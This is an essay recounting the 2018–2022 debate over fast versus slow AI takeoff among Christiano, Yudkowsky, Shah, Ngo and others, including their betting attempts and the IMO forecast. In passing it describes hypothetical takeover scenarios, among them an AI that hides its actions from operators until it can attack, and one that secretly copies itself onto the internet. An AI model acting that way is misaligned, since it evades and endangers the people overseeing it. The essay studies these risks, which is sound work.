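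The 2018 essays convinced Kokotajlo that a slow takeoff was possible and deserved serious consideration, but not that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were "probably wrong". Most of his objections show that a reader could accept all of Christiano's reasoning about economic growth and still have no good reason to stop worrying about a sudden loss of control. If many readers did stop worrying because of that reasoning, they were mistaken about its relevance, and that mistake is easier to make when nobody points it out.

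If researchers adopted the slow-takeoff view because its opponents had published no full reply, that is also less damning than conformity. Readers who weigh the published arguments and side with the better-supported view are doing roughly what they should, and the other side is partly at fault if it hasn't written its arguments down. The requests for a rebuttal suggest that at least some readers had noticed that one side was missing. They could reasonably have taken three years without a full reply as weak evidence that no strong reply existed. That evidence was misleading, because Kokotajlo had objections he hadn't written up and Yudkowsky had chosen to spend his time on other things.

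If opinion had moved because the other side was silent, it should have moved at least partway back once that side started to argue again in late 2021. It does not seem to have done so. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who still expects something close to the old scenario, wrote that the vast majority of his colleagues regarded it as somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". This is only his impression, and there may be another reason opinion did not return, since many people had meanwhile taken the way language models improved as evidence for gradual progress. Still, the apparent lack of a reversal counts somewhat against the idea that silence was the main cause.

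### What people were supposed to have shifted from

Issa Rice, who had recently read through the takeoff arguments for a modelling project, questioned Kokotajlo about the original view. As Rice understood it, Yudkowsky and Bostrom expected one team to discover the final piece of "deep math" needed for AGI, combine it with everything already known, and pull far ahead of the world. Rice thought Kokotajlo's scenario was different, because in it the tools already exist but nobody has yet spent enough on them, so the first project to do so gains a lead. That requires investors to have overlooked an enormous opportunity, which Christiano argued they won't do.

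Kokotajlo answered that he had always taken Yudkowsky and Bostrom to believe in this second scenario. He had pre-ordered *Superintelligence* and read it keenly, and he remembered the story about a final insight as an illustration of how fast things could go. Rice reread two chapters of the book and was frustrated that Bostrom lists many possibilities, including one in which a missing insight lets AI leap from below human level to far above it "without even touching the intermediary rungs", but never says which he thinks most likely. Kokotajlo wished Bostrom had said, and thought he hadn't because people hold failed predictions against their authors and praise vague ones.

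Yudkowsky's position was also unclear. Rice observed that Yudkowsky stopped writing about the deep mathematics of intelligence some time after 2011 and began talking about very large neural networks around 2016. As far as Rice knew, Yudkowsky had never said which parts of his older writings on takeoff he still believed, or explained how he expected takeoff to go given later developments in machine learning. Kokotajlo defended him by saying that nearly everyone else had predicted worse. Even if that is true, a reader in 2021 could not learn from it what to believe. Anyone who wanted to hold the MIRI view on its merits would have had to work out which of the 2008 arguments applied to systems like GPT-3, while Christiano's essay already discussed present-day machine learning. This supports Kokotajlo's explanation, and it also gives readers a legitimate reason for having preferred Christiano's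 view.

### Converts and newcomers

Rice also noted that nobody knew what share of AI safety researchers had switched from expecting a fast takeoff to expecting a slow one, or how much of the change in opinion came from newcomers who already held different views. Kokotajlo did not dispute this. If 35 people in a field of 50 expect a fast takeoff, and 100 newcomers join, of whom 20 do, the share expecting a fast takeoff falls from 70% to 37% (55 out of 150) without anyone changing their mind.

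This distinction matters because Filan's remark and Yudkowsky's reply both describe people who drifted away from the older view, and someone who entered the field in 2018 had never held it. Rice falls between the two groups, since he had been reading LessWrong since about 2010 but only started to put significant time into AI safety in 2017. The slow-takeoff view would win by default most easily among newcomers, who would come across Christiano's essays as current writing and Yudkowsky's case as an archive. Newcomers could also have conformed, by picking up the views common in the offices they joined. To tell whether people had conformed or the view had won by default, someone would have had to question the same people at two different times and ask the newcomers what they had read.

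Kokotajlo had one indirect sign that gradualist views were common. He wrote that many people now expected plenty of frightening but survivable accidents, which would persuade the world to take AI risk seriously before it was too late. He thought this expectation only made sense if takeoff was fairly slow, and slower than the 2018 essays justified.

### Rohin Shah's reasons

Rohin Shah expected something like this. He had turned to AI safety in about 2017, during his doctorate at Berkeley, so he was closer to a newcomer than a convert. He explained his view in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, which published a summary, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*. He put the chance that AI would turn out safe at about 90%, even if nobody did extra work for the sake of the long-term future. His main reason was that he expected gradual development, which would let developers see problems in weaker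 systems first. They would correct these problems, since nobody wants to build an AI that works against its owners. He also expected AI systems to become easier to understand as they grew more capable, because they would come to use human concepts.

Shah thought the weak point in his case was his expectation that developers would solve the underlying problems. Critics expected them to apply patches that would fail in stronger systems, and he wrote that he didn't know why their intuitions differed. He also disagreed with Christiano on a point where agreeing would have helped his case. Christiano had argued that people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible. Shah replied that AI risk might take longer because it was not a clean problem, since nobody could state it without vague ideas such as "trying to do something". He would have had little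 reason to raise this if he were simply deferring to Christiano.

In a long forum discussion in early 2020, he defended the gradual view against a counterexample. He argued that AI can leap ahead suddenly only if it is fragile, meaning that a slightly altered version of a working design doesn't work at all. Otherwise somebody will build the slightly worse version first. But researchers mostly proceed by trial and error, changing a design a little and keeping what helps, and that method almost never finds fragile designs. His opponent's counterexample was a company that spends a billion dollars on an automated search for neural network designs. The search might improve its designs gradually internally and still produce an AGI when no earlier system had come close.

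Shah asked why anyone would go from a million-dollar search to a billion-dollar one without trying a ten-million-dollar one first. The opponent conceded that there would probably be smaller searches, perhaps even a hundred-million-dollar one just before the last, but doubted that its results would warn anybody. Shah answered that he was arguing against a sudden leap and was more uncertain about whether the results would give a warning. He accepted that his opponents' reasoning would be stronger if AI did leap ahead, and said that data showing a large discontinuity in deep learning would be evidence against his view.

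People can come up with reasons after adopting a view, and those who explain themselves at such length don't represent the whole field. Still, Shah was specific where Yudkowsky's sports fan becomes vague, and Shah's main argument for optimism assumed the gradual takeoff he had separately defended.

The summary presented Shah's 90% as unusually optimistic for the field. A reader objected in a comment on *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, worried that people would reason that "all these high status people think AI x-risk [existential risk] is very likely" and conclude that they should too. Shah may or may not have been an outlier, since few researchers had published a number and a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to bring someone into the field. In 2019, at least one person close to the debate thought that social pressure in AI safety pushed people towards alarm.

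## September 2021: Yudkowsky's charge in the conversations with Ngo and Christiano

MIRI's first full reply to *Takeoff speeds* came three and a half years after the essay and began in a conversation about another subject. On 14 September 2021 Ngo was questioning Yudkowsky in a private chatroom about how very capable AI systems would pursue goals. Takeoff kept coming up, and near the end of the session, which appears in Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for his biggest disagreement with Christiano's essay. Yudkowsky spent most of that evening going through the essay section by section. Christiano joined him at a quarter past ten, and they argued until after midnight. Yudkowsky added long comments the next day.

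Yudkowsky had previously complained that people drifted towards gradualism because nobody argued with them. In these conversations he argued against it himself. His objections to the reasoning and his claims about the people who accepted it need different evidence, but he mixed them together, sometimes in a single paragraph.

### The default that nobody defended

Yudkowsky's main objection was that Christiano assumed smooth progress, showed that each argument for a sudden takeoff might fail, and then treated his assumption as established. He asked what people would think of a mirror-universe essay that assumed fast takeoff by default and carefully showed that various arguments for slow takeoff might not hold. Either essay could persuade a reader of its author's starting assumption.

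Christiano based his default on the ordinary history of technology. But he discussed few examples of smooth progress, so nobody could check whether they resembled AI. Yudkowsky suspected that readers were picturing something like chipmaking, where many competitors make small improvements that add up to perhaps 10% a year. As contrasting cases, he offered Amazon and Bitcoin. He could think of no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. Nor had anyone launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

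Those examples prove no more than chipmaking does, because Yudkowsky picked famous successes. Neither man mentioned AI Impacts' survey of 38 technological trends that night, although it had been public for more than a year and was the closest thing to evidence about what the default should be.

Yudkowsky's more precise objection was to Christiano's claim that a slightly worse AI would have nearly as large an effect. He argued that performance can jump without much technical advance, as when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in playing strength with few new ideas. He also argued that a small gain in ability can completely change an AI's behaviour, and so its effects on the world. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would behave itself, because they would catch it otherwise, while an AI that could hide everything might attack.

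Yudkowsky applied the same approach to humans and chimpanzees. Christiano had set that case aside because evolution was not selecting for usefulness. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it kept the default view on the grounds that conditions were different then and AI may develop differently. He thought the case shows which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet a brain that became good at chipping flint axes could, much later, build nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change to something like a chimpanzee brain can open up many skills at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar change.

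Christiano's definition of slow takeoff also requires an AI general enough to double the world economy in four years, but not so general that it can build a much better AI and end the process early. Yudkowsky accepted that the first general systems would probably be crude, cruder than a chimpanzee's brain. But he pointed out that this left open how long they would stay crude once a company gave them a hundred times more computation. He was right that Christiano had not answered this question.

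Christiano replied that night that if some system could go from modest to overwhelming in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. A simple model shows the reasoning. Suppose people improve AI by 10 units a year, and an AI of quality *x* adds another 0.1*x* units a year. When *x* reaches 100, the AI contributes as much as the people do, and total progress is 20 units a year, twice the original pace. Progress keeps speeding up after that, but it jumps only if the 0.1 figure rises abruptly.

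Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, in effect saying that the change to runaway growth can be sharp. A reader objected that in a reactor the amount of fissile material sets the multiplication factor, while the number of neutrons is what grows. In self-improving AI, the same ability would have to both set the multiplication factor and grow, so we can't tell from the reactor alone how sharp the change would be. Christiano also described a case in which he would expect a hard takeoff: people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day they become willing.

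This objection is entirely about takeoff, and a reader can judge it without knowing anyone's motives. It weakens Christiano's default but does not offer another. Yudkowsky acknowledged the next day that the gradual scenario was possible and that a few industries had developed that way.

The argument continued in a group discussion from 23 September to 2 October. According to MIRI's summary, Bensinger argued that AGI's properties are a question of computer science, and Yudkowsky argued that gradualism predicts too little variation between individual humans. Yudkowsky's point seems to be that people with nearly identical brains differ in ability more than one would expect if small differences in design had small effects. Both arguments are again about takeoff, not about the people who hold views on it.

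### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky also said that the kind of people "taken in" by Christiano's essay had believed Hanson in 2008 and had then been surprised by three systems. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and later that year DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far better than specialists had expected. On Yudkowsky's account, Hanson's view did not allow for sharp progress in Go, a language model as general as GPT-3, or a laboratory so far ahead of everyone else in protein folding. If gradualists had been surprised where others were not, that would be good evidence of a flaw in how they judged arguments.

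Christiano replied that Yudkowsky was overestimating the break in the Go trend. He said that individual programmers had led computer Go before DeepMind, and that a large laboratory can easily make progress on a problem nobody has spent much money on. He didn't expect that to happen with AGI, because by then the industry would have invested trillions. He admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail.

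Christiano looked at the numbers for Go a week later, in a further conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, the rating system that chess players use. DeepMind rated AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano had first estimated the lead at five or six years. After allowing for faster hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates differences between very strong programs, he settled on about ten. AI Impacts counted jumps of ten years or more as discontinuities, so by Christiano's estimate Go is a borderline case in Yudkowsky's favour.

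It is harder to show that the jump surprised gradualists in particular. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he had not predicted in 2014 that a program would beat the best Go players within two years, and that he couldn't remember anyone else doing so. Bostrom, who took sudden takeoff very seriously, wrote in 2014 that programs might beat the world champion in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate. Yudkowsky also recalled that superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. A reader looked up the forecast on Good Judgment Open and found 65% on the day before the match. By then AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, and many people had changed their minds. AlphaGo surprised nearly everybody, so it's poor evidence about the judgment of one side.

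Commenters argued at length about GPT-3. Christiano wrote that it was much closer to what he had expected than to what Yudkowsky's view implied. Matthew Barnett, who had been tracking language models, plotted their scores on a standard test of predicting text and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. The essayist Gwern thought this missed the point, because the model's abilities had shocked people, such as its ability to pick up a new task from a few examples. He asked who in 2018 had predicted that a model of that size would do this. Barnett knew of nobody, but he answered that people rarely make such specific predictions, and that gradualists could only be wrong about this if they had predicted something else.

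Yudkowsky sided with Gwern and compared the gradualist position to a shell game in which a system suddenly gains abilities, and someone finds a smooth line underneath, then tells everyone to expect AGI's visible abilities to grow smoothly too. Another reader cited early results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 text tasks. Average scores on part of the collection rose slowly until models reached about ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), then rose much faster. Someone else replied that the selection of tasks might explain this. If contributors mostly submitted tasks that small models couldn't do, and models improve fastest when about halfway to mastering a task, the average would start rising faster anyway.

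Much of this argument was about which measure of progress mattered. GPT-3 looks like a fairly gradual advance in scores and revenue, but its new abilities look sudden, and nobody had a good way of predicting from the scores when a model would first become able to do something.

AlphaFold 2 is a similar case. Yudkowsky himself said that it had made no visible difference to economic output. Christiano had no idea what it was good for and guessed that its value was small. He said he would be surprised by research that produced something worth far more than it had cost. That standard is clear, but very few scientific achievements would meet it and so count against his view. AlphaFold 2 did not meet it because it earned little, though Yudkowsky could still count it as evidence against Christiano's view because it astonished specialists.

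Christiano then asked about Yudkowsky's own record. As far as anyone could draw predictions for 2015 to 2020 from Yudkowsky's views, Christiano thought they had been "much more wrong than right". Yudkowsky replied that events had gone further from Hanson's position than he had expected, "which sure is a case of me being wrong". He was counting the error partly in his favour, which makes some sense. If one person guesses 10, another guesses 50 and the answer is 80, the second guess is closer, though still far off. But this compares Yudkowsky with Hanson. Christiano expected much faster AI progress than Hanson did, so to show that Christiano was wrong, Yudkowsky needed cases where the two of them would have made different predictions beforehand. They spent much of the following months looking for some that they could bet on.

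### Readers who nod along

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's readers were so easily persuaded because abstract arguments sound like research papers, and therefore like "other things you were supposed to believe". He thought his own replies were easier to object to because they were more concrete. In one example from the same commentary, an AI inside DeepMind improves itself while the staff debate whether to alert Holden Karnofsky and decide not to. The AI then hides a copy of itself on the internet. Yudkowsky added that readers tend to treat a story like this as the foundation of his whole view, so that changing one detail seems to refute everything.

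This is a plausible account of how a weak argument could survive. The rest of the charge repeats his complaint from earlier in the year that people never run out of new arguments for slow takeoff. He added that when reality contradicts one of these arguments, about a third of its believers notice, and they go back for another one anyway. He predicted that by the end of the world, effective altruists would believe whichever slow-takeoff argument had not yet been refuted in a way that even they could see. His "a third" is a figure of speech, and he gave no count or examples of people who had behaved like this. He also said that he was tired and no longer had the energy for calm arguments.

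Christiano found the line about people being caught out frustrating and condescending, and called it bluster. Yudkowsky acknowledged this and wrote that Christiano belonged to a "distinct and more clueful class" than the early effective altruists who had agreed with Hanson. He also excused Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, and credited him with predicting their success. With those exceptions, the charge no longer applied to anyone he had named, only to an audience. It could well be true of many people in that audience, but nobody could check it.

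One reader supported Yudkowsky from experience, writing that some people nodded along with Christiano because his view let them believe in a rosier world, where they could feel useful without having a plan for the hardest problems. But the reader thought Christiano's world was in some ways more frightening than Yudkowsky's, because weaker AI systems could upset any careful plan before anyone carried it out, and fairly stupid ones might kill everyone first. The reader thought the view appealed to people because such problems at least look easier to think about. This is one person's impression.

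The replies to one of Yudkowsky's arguments give a better idea of how gradualists were reading him. He had told Ngo that regulation holds back the economy more than technology does. Researchers could design a vaccine in a day, but approval took far longer, and builders could make cheap houses that the law did not allow. AI might therefore become extremely capable without much effect on growth, until it was powerful enough to ignore the rules. Ngo didn't find this compelling. Christiano thought some places might refuse to build things but the whole world probably wouldn't, and he listed factories, solar panels and robots among the things AI could improve. Rohin Shah, who had defended gradual takeoff at length the year before, added a note a week later saying that the argument was a fair point and "updates me somewhat towards fast takeoff". The three reached different conclusions about the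 same argument, which would be less likely if the others were merely deferring to Christiano.

The comments also give some evidence for Kokotajlo's milder explanation, that gradualism had won by default. One reader assumed that Yudkowsky hadn't read *Takeoff speeds* until that September, and he replied that he had read it when it came out. Another reader said it was quite hard to tell what he had read when he hadn't written about the subject for a while. A third called the commentary the first proper response from MIRI, and doubted that everyone had known Yudkowsky still believed in a hard takeoff.

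### Secrets and immodesty

On 15 September Yudkowsky connected Christiano's essay with an idea from the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel argues that innovation has slowed partly because people stopped believing in "secrets", meaning things that few people know but that someone could find out. To look for a secret, you have to believe you might know something important that others have missed, and Thiel thinks this has come to seem rude.

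Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view implied that there are no secrets on the way to AGI. If a path were neglected, one company might spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else had spent a hundred million, and it would pull far ahead. Christiano's view excludes this because investors will already know which paths are promising and will have funded all of them. Yudkowsky said he had written fiction about a world like that, where companies keep vaccine factories ready because somebody has calculated how profitable they would be in a pandemic, but that nobody on Earth had done so before Covid-19. The Wright brothers built an aeroplane while most spending on transport went elsewhere, and in his telling AlphaGo came from a team of about fifteen people whose approach no other team of that size was trying.

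As an argument about investment, this bears directly on takeoff, and Christiano had partly answered it the night before. He estimated spending at about $10 billion a year on AI research and around $100 billion on computer hardware research, and he expected the total to reach trillions before AI became transformative. He thought that with so many people looking, a small group would struggle to find anything large that the others had missed. He conceded that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

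A reader pointed out that the gradual view excludes only a single secret so large that it unlocks both growth of 30% a year and machines that surround the sun to collect its energy. There could still be dozens of secrets worth a billion dollars each, which different companies would discover at different times. Yudkowsky had described the gradual view as requiring a great many tiny innovations, a more extreme position than Christiano needed to defend.

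In the same passage, Yudkowsky made his claim about psychology. He said he would not accept Christiano's premise as a default, imposed through an unspoken pressure "against being so immodest and inegalitarian" as to think that anyone might get far ahead. He noted that this was the same fault he had attacked in *Inadequate Equilibria*. But he gave no example of a person who had felt this pressure or changed their mind because of it. Christiano had also argued openly for the premise in his essay, explaining why an investor would have paid for a weaker system six months earlier.

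Modesty might not favour Christiano anyway. Someone who expects a neglected path to AGI must think that investors are missing something. But Yudkowsky pointed out that anyone who is sure there will be no such path must already know roughly where the path to AGI lies, and very few people could claim that in 2021. Such knowledge would itself be one of Thiel's secrets, though Yudkowsky allowed that Christiano might have it. A reader with no confidence in their own judgment ought to have been unsure about both positions.

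### People who doubt in silence

Late on 14 September Christiano said that if things felt "crazy" in AI for four years before the end, he and Yudkowsky would need to be careful about what "crazy" meant. Yudkowsky suggested that many people would be looking around nervously and wondering privately whether he had been right. They would not be allowed to wonder aloud because of the "public pravda" (a reference to the Soviet party newspaper), so each would go on thinking that they must be wrong. This is the same effect as in the smoke-filled room experiment, but across a whole field instead of among three students.

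He was describing a possible future and did not say it was already happening in 2021. Christiano answered by defining "crazy" in measurable terms, as things like Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research.

Silent doubters leave no record, so the idea is hard to test from published arguments. An anonymous survey could have compared people's private views with what they said in public, but neither man mentioned one. In the comments on the transcripts, people disagreed with gradualism freely, and one wrote a long defence of Yudkowsky's position. But Yudkowsky had founded the website, and agreeing with him there carried little risk. Researchers at universities or AI companies may have felt less free to do so.

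In the conversation of 20 and 21 September, Cotra took Yudkowsky to be giving a chance of more than two-thirds that AI would destroy the world by 2030. She had inferred this from an old bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start and would get $200 back if the world survived. Yudkowsky gains $100 if the world ends and loses $100 if it doesn't, so the bet breaks even at a probability of one half. In the comments he said that people systematically misread him in ways that make him sound stranger and more extreme, and that several careful people had seen the transcript without noticing the mistake. Cotra agreed that she had misread the odds and blamed the unusual format of the bet. The example supports him and, unlike most of what he said about other people's thinking, was specific enough to check, but it is a single mistake about a confusing bet.

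### A demand made of one side

Yudkowsky made his complaint about Ngo earlier on 14 September, before anyone had discussed Christiano's essay in detail. It concerned expected utility theory, a rule for choosing under uncertainty. You multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. A 60% chance of something worth 10 comes to 6, so you would choose it over a certain 5. Yudkowsky thought any mind capable of solving hard new problems would work roughly like this, which was partly why he expected powerful AI to pursue its goals dangerously.

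Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance. He said that people easily overrate an elegant theory that fits the data they already have, and that about the only reliable protection is to make predictions that could turn out false. Yudkowsky replied that the theory's predictions are so basic that they look like common sense, for example that people want some things more than others and act on what they think is likely. He added that there were only two known cases of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings. He said someone lost in a forest doesn't wait for a tested theory of forests before working out which way is north. Ngo answered that with only two cases, it was a serious omission that nobody had used the theory to predict anything about them.

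When *Takeoff speeds* came up later that afternoon, Yudkowsky asked if it had occurred to Ngo to demand detailed predictions from the theories in that essay too. He said he was suspicious of this kind of criticism because "certain sentences tend to be uttered on incredibly selective occasions". The question was fair, since Ngo had called Christiano's arguments for substantial progress before takeoff "pretty strong", but Ngo didn't answer it directly before the session ended. Christiano's essay does make a testable claim about the order of the four-year and one-year doublings, and within hours Christiano was offering forecasts and asking Yudkowsky for his, so demanding predictions from both sides would not obviously have helped Yudkowsky.

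Earlier in the session, Yudkowsky had guessed at Ngo's reasoning, and Ngo was able to correct him. They were discussing how governments had handled Covid-19, and Ngo suggested one possible lesson, that governments will restrict new technologies at enormous cost to avoid small risks. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and said it wasn't sane. Soares, who was moderating, told him to be careful about ad hominem remarks, because Ngo might not be thinking what Yudkowsky imagined. Ngo then explained that the lesson he had suggested was not his main prediction. He had only wanted to show that Yudkowsky was choosing the gloomiest reading of the facts. The exchange had little to do with takeoff, but it shows that a guess about someone's reasoning can easily be wrong, and can go uncorrected if they are not there to answer.

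Yudkowsky attributed much of Ngo's criticism to modesty. He said that most effective altruists were bad at thinking explicitly about how to weigh evidence, and that those connected with Open Philanthropy and the Future of Humanity Institute were not much better. Ngo rejected this in the comments, saying he was defending rigour, which would be valuable "even if you're the only person in the world". He worried that expected utility theory, outside a few artificial problems, might be too vague to predict anything, however deep it seemed to those who used it. Yudkowsky answered that Ngo was treating the theory like Newton's theory of gravity, when it was closer to arithmetic or probability, and that he should ask whether real AI systems would resemble the theory.

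John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, offered an advance prediction of the kind Ngo had asked for. Bacteria can often turn one chemical into another and back again, and doing both at once wastes energy. Wentworth predicted that if bacteria use resources efficiently, it should be possible to assign every chemical in the cell a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. He did not know if anyone had tested this. A reader called the prediction a very useful example and wanted more like it, since more examples might help others understand what Yudkowsky meant.

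Wentworth also thought Yudkowsky's way of arguing was hard on the people he argued with. Yudkowsky kept saying that Ngo was missing a concept and that he didn't know how to make Ngo see it, which Wentworth found "extremely frustrating" to be told repeatedly. Wentworth said he could see one of these concepts himself but knew no quick way to teach it either, and suggested that people might try some courses in physics and economics. Adam Shimi, who studied how AI safety researchers reach their conclusions, thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood Ngo's request. In Shimi's view, Ngo was only asking "why should we take your word on it?" and Yudkowsky had replied as though Ngo wanted him to be humble.

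Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but asked what other people should believe when they don't have time to acquire them. Someone who cannot see the insight and has no successful predictions to go by would also be deferring if they accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion, because their only reason would be that he holds it.

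## September 2021 to February 2022: the attempt to settle the matter by bets, and how the forecasts turned out

Christiano answered the charge that people like him kept being surprised mainly by offering to bet. He first did so in the chatroom on 14 September 2021, asking to put bets about 2025 on the record so that it would be clearer afterwards whose view events had supported. In November, in the comments on the published transcript, he widened the offer to any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose.

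Christiano explained why he wanted to bet in the comments on his discussion with Yudkowsky. He argued that someone with a better understanding of how technology develops should make better predictions about everyday events, long before takeoff. He admitted that he constantly saw apparent evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as a machine learning paper with a surprisingly large effect or a laboratory that failed to invest in scaling. He thought he saw more evidence for his own view, but he did not trust himself to count fairly after the fact. If Yudkowsky's predictions did about as well as his own where they disagreed, he would take Yudkowsky's view more seriously.

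Yudkowsky had once compared people who misread their own beliefs to a sports fan who backs down when someone offers a bet. The comparison does not fit Christiano, who was the one offering to bet, but it might fit some of his readers, who had not bet anything.

Yudkowsky replied that the two views agree about the near future. He described his own as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that continues until it ends the world smoothly. He and Christiano would therefore both predict the next few years by "extrapolating straight lines while those are available". Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write up his view of the next five years and take the credit if it came true. Christiano answered that if they really did agree, Yudkowsky should not say in five years that the world had looked the way he said it would.

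### Why they found so little to bet on

Christiano thought he and Yudkowsky probably did disagree about how often surprising things happen. No single event could settle that, so he wanted to bet on a batch of events. In his example, he gives each of eight events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none of them happens, that outcome was about twice as likely under Christiano's numbers, because (0.96 / 0.88)⁸ is about 2. If exactly one happens, that outcome was about 1.6 times as likely under Yudkowsky's. Eight such bets would have provided modest but useful evidence, but the two never found that many.

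Bets about money, the obvious common measure of how much people care about a technology, were hard to set up because Yudkowsky thought regulation and inertia would keep most inventions from earning much, however clever they were. Christiano said the main thing he learned from the September conversation was that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to come out of nowhere with a very profitable model, even if someone could do so with one that ended the world. This removed most of the cases where their forecasts might have differed.

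Yudkowsky also spread his expectations very widely. He told Christiano he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing system, stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere adopted it within two. He said he might be talked into a bet in which Christiano described how Codex would develop and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else but that". Christiano's median forecast for machine translation in 2024 was that it would work in real time, about as well as a fairly strong bilingual speaker typing at full speed, and that the market would earn very little. Yudkowsky also expected the market to earn little.

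Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most sharply about a "core of generality", a point at which an AI would have the last piece it needed to think about anything. Yudkowsky expected the world to end soon after that point, so he would have little chance to collect on a bet about it. Christiano did not believe in such a core, but he accepted that the two of them might make the same predictions about what came before it. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky should not claim that people with his worldview had made great predictions or that people with the opposing one had made bad ones.

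Yudkowsky conceded something similar about GPT-3. He still thought its new abilities had been shocking. For example, people could get useful work out of it just by wording their requests well, without retraining it. But he granted that such statements are no good for betting, and that naming the right milestone in advance is much harder than recognising it in hindsight.

Yudkowsky had said that reality kept refuting the gradualists and that they kept failing to notice. This charge is weaker if his view and theirs predict nearly the same events before takeoff. Few of those events could then refute one view and not the other, so a gradualist who doesn't change their mind is ignoring very little evidence. As Christiano acknowledged, a forecaster with a wide spread of expectations does score better when something odd happens, but they score worse in all the months when nothing odd happens.

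In their later conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to their underlying disagreement when they argued about human evolution. Yudkowsky imagined an investor who owns a company that breeds faster cheetahs. For most of history, that investor would have had no reason to copy humans, who ran slowly. Human intelligence made people faster only once there was enough of it to build cars, and by then humans had nearly taken over. He suggested that AI might likewise earn little and attract little investment until it was close to taking over. Christiano replied that the relevant question was when AI would start to help people design better robots and help AI researchers build better AI. He thought mediocre versions would be spectacularly valuable for that, years before any takeover. He also claimed that, even without tools, a human brain adapted to an elephant's body would outperform an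 ordinary elephant, since good brains are useful for nearly everything. Yudkowsky called this a strange viewpoint and wondered if it was a crux of their disagreement.

### EfficientZero

Around the start of November 2021, Yudkowsky shared a new paper that he thought might be "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". It described EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, or 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky believed DeepMind had trained its MuZero program on 200 million frames, so the improvement seemed to be possibly as large as 2,000-fold.

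EfficientZero's gain over MuZero was much smaller than the comparison with 200 million frames suggested. That figure belonged to MuZero-Reanalyze, a more efficient version of MuZero that replays old frames (the ordinary one needed 20 billion), and MuZero-Reanalyze had also reached higher scores than EfficientZero. Gwern estimated that it would have needed about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to do equally well. Christiano guessed that the benchmark had improved about fourfold and then twofold in the two previous years, so he considered another fourfold gain ordinary. The best earlier result came from a small academic group, not from DeepMind, and EfficientZero largely combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching through moves. Christiano would have been more surprised if DeepMind had tried hard for the same result and failed. Beth Barnes, another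 AI safety researcher, asked a friend at DeepMind, who told her that the company had tried the method before it cared about learning from little data, found that it did not help, and ignored it for a while. DeepMind published a very similar result of its own at about the same time.

Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's view required him to "either defy or excuse" EfficientZero. Karnofsky later asked why the discussion had not paused once the estimated gain fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky agreed that it should have, because a fourfold gain over two years is the normal speed of software improvement and did not challenge Christiano's view. On 26 November he told Christiano, "you win a Bayes point", meaning credit for the better forecast. He said he had rushed in without allowing for authors' tendency to describe their results in the most exciting way they can. His own model had allowed for a big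 jump, while Christiano had expected none, and the jump mostly did not occur.

Christiano did not give it much weight either, calling it a small update that needed to be part of a larger portfolio. He said it was good for people to flag possible counterevidence without having to stake a lot on it.

### The Olympiad bet

The one clear disagreement they found was about school mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has six problems, and a gold medal usually takes five full solutions. Yudkowsky asked what automated theorem provers should be unable to do within five years, and Christiano said that winning a gold medal was significantly more than five years away. Yudkowsky said a gold in 2024 would not surprise him much, because the field seemed to be waiting for some key trick. Christiano put the chance of a 2024 gold at about 1%, then 2%, and the chance of a gold by the end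 of 2025 below 4%. A reader pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8% for 2025, and Yudkowsky said his own figure was at least 16%.

Christiano then looked through old contests and found that in some years solving four problems had been enough for gold. He raised his probability to 8% and fixed the terms in February 2022. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) defines the event as an AI built before the contest being able to win gold at the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad, under the contest's time limits. He separately gave a 4% chance that such an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest as problem 6, or as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky gave no number for the hardest problem.

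| Forecast for 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold | 8% | over 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | none given | No |

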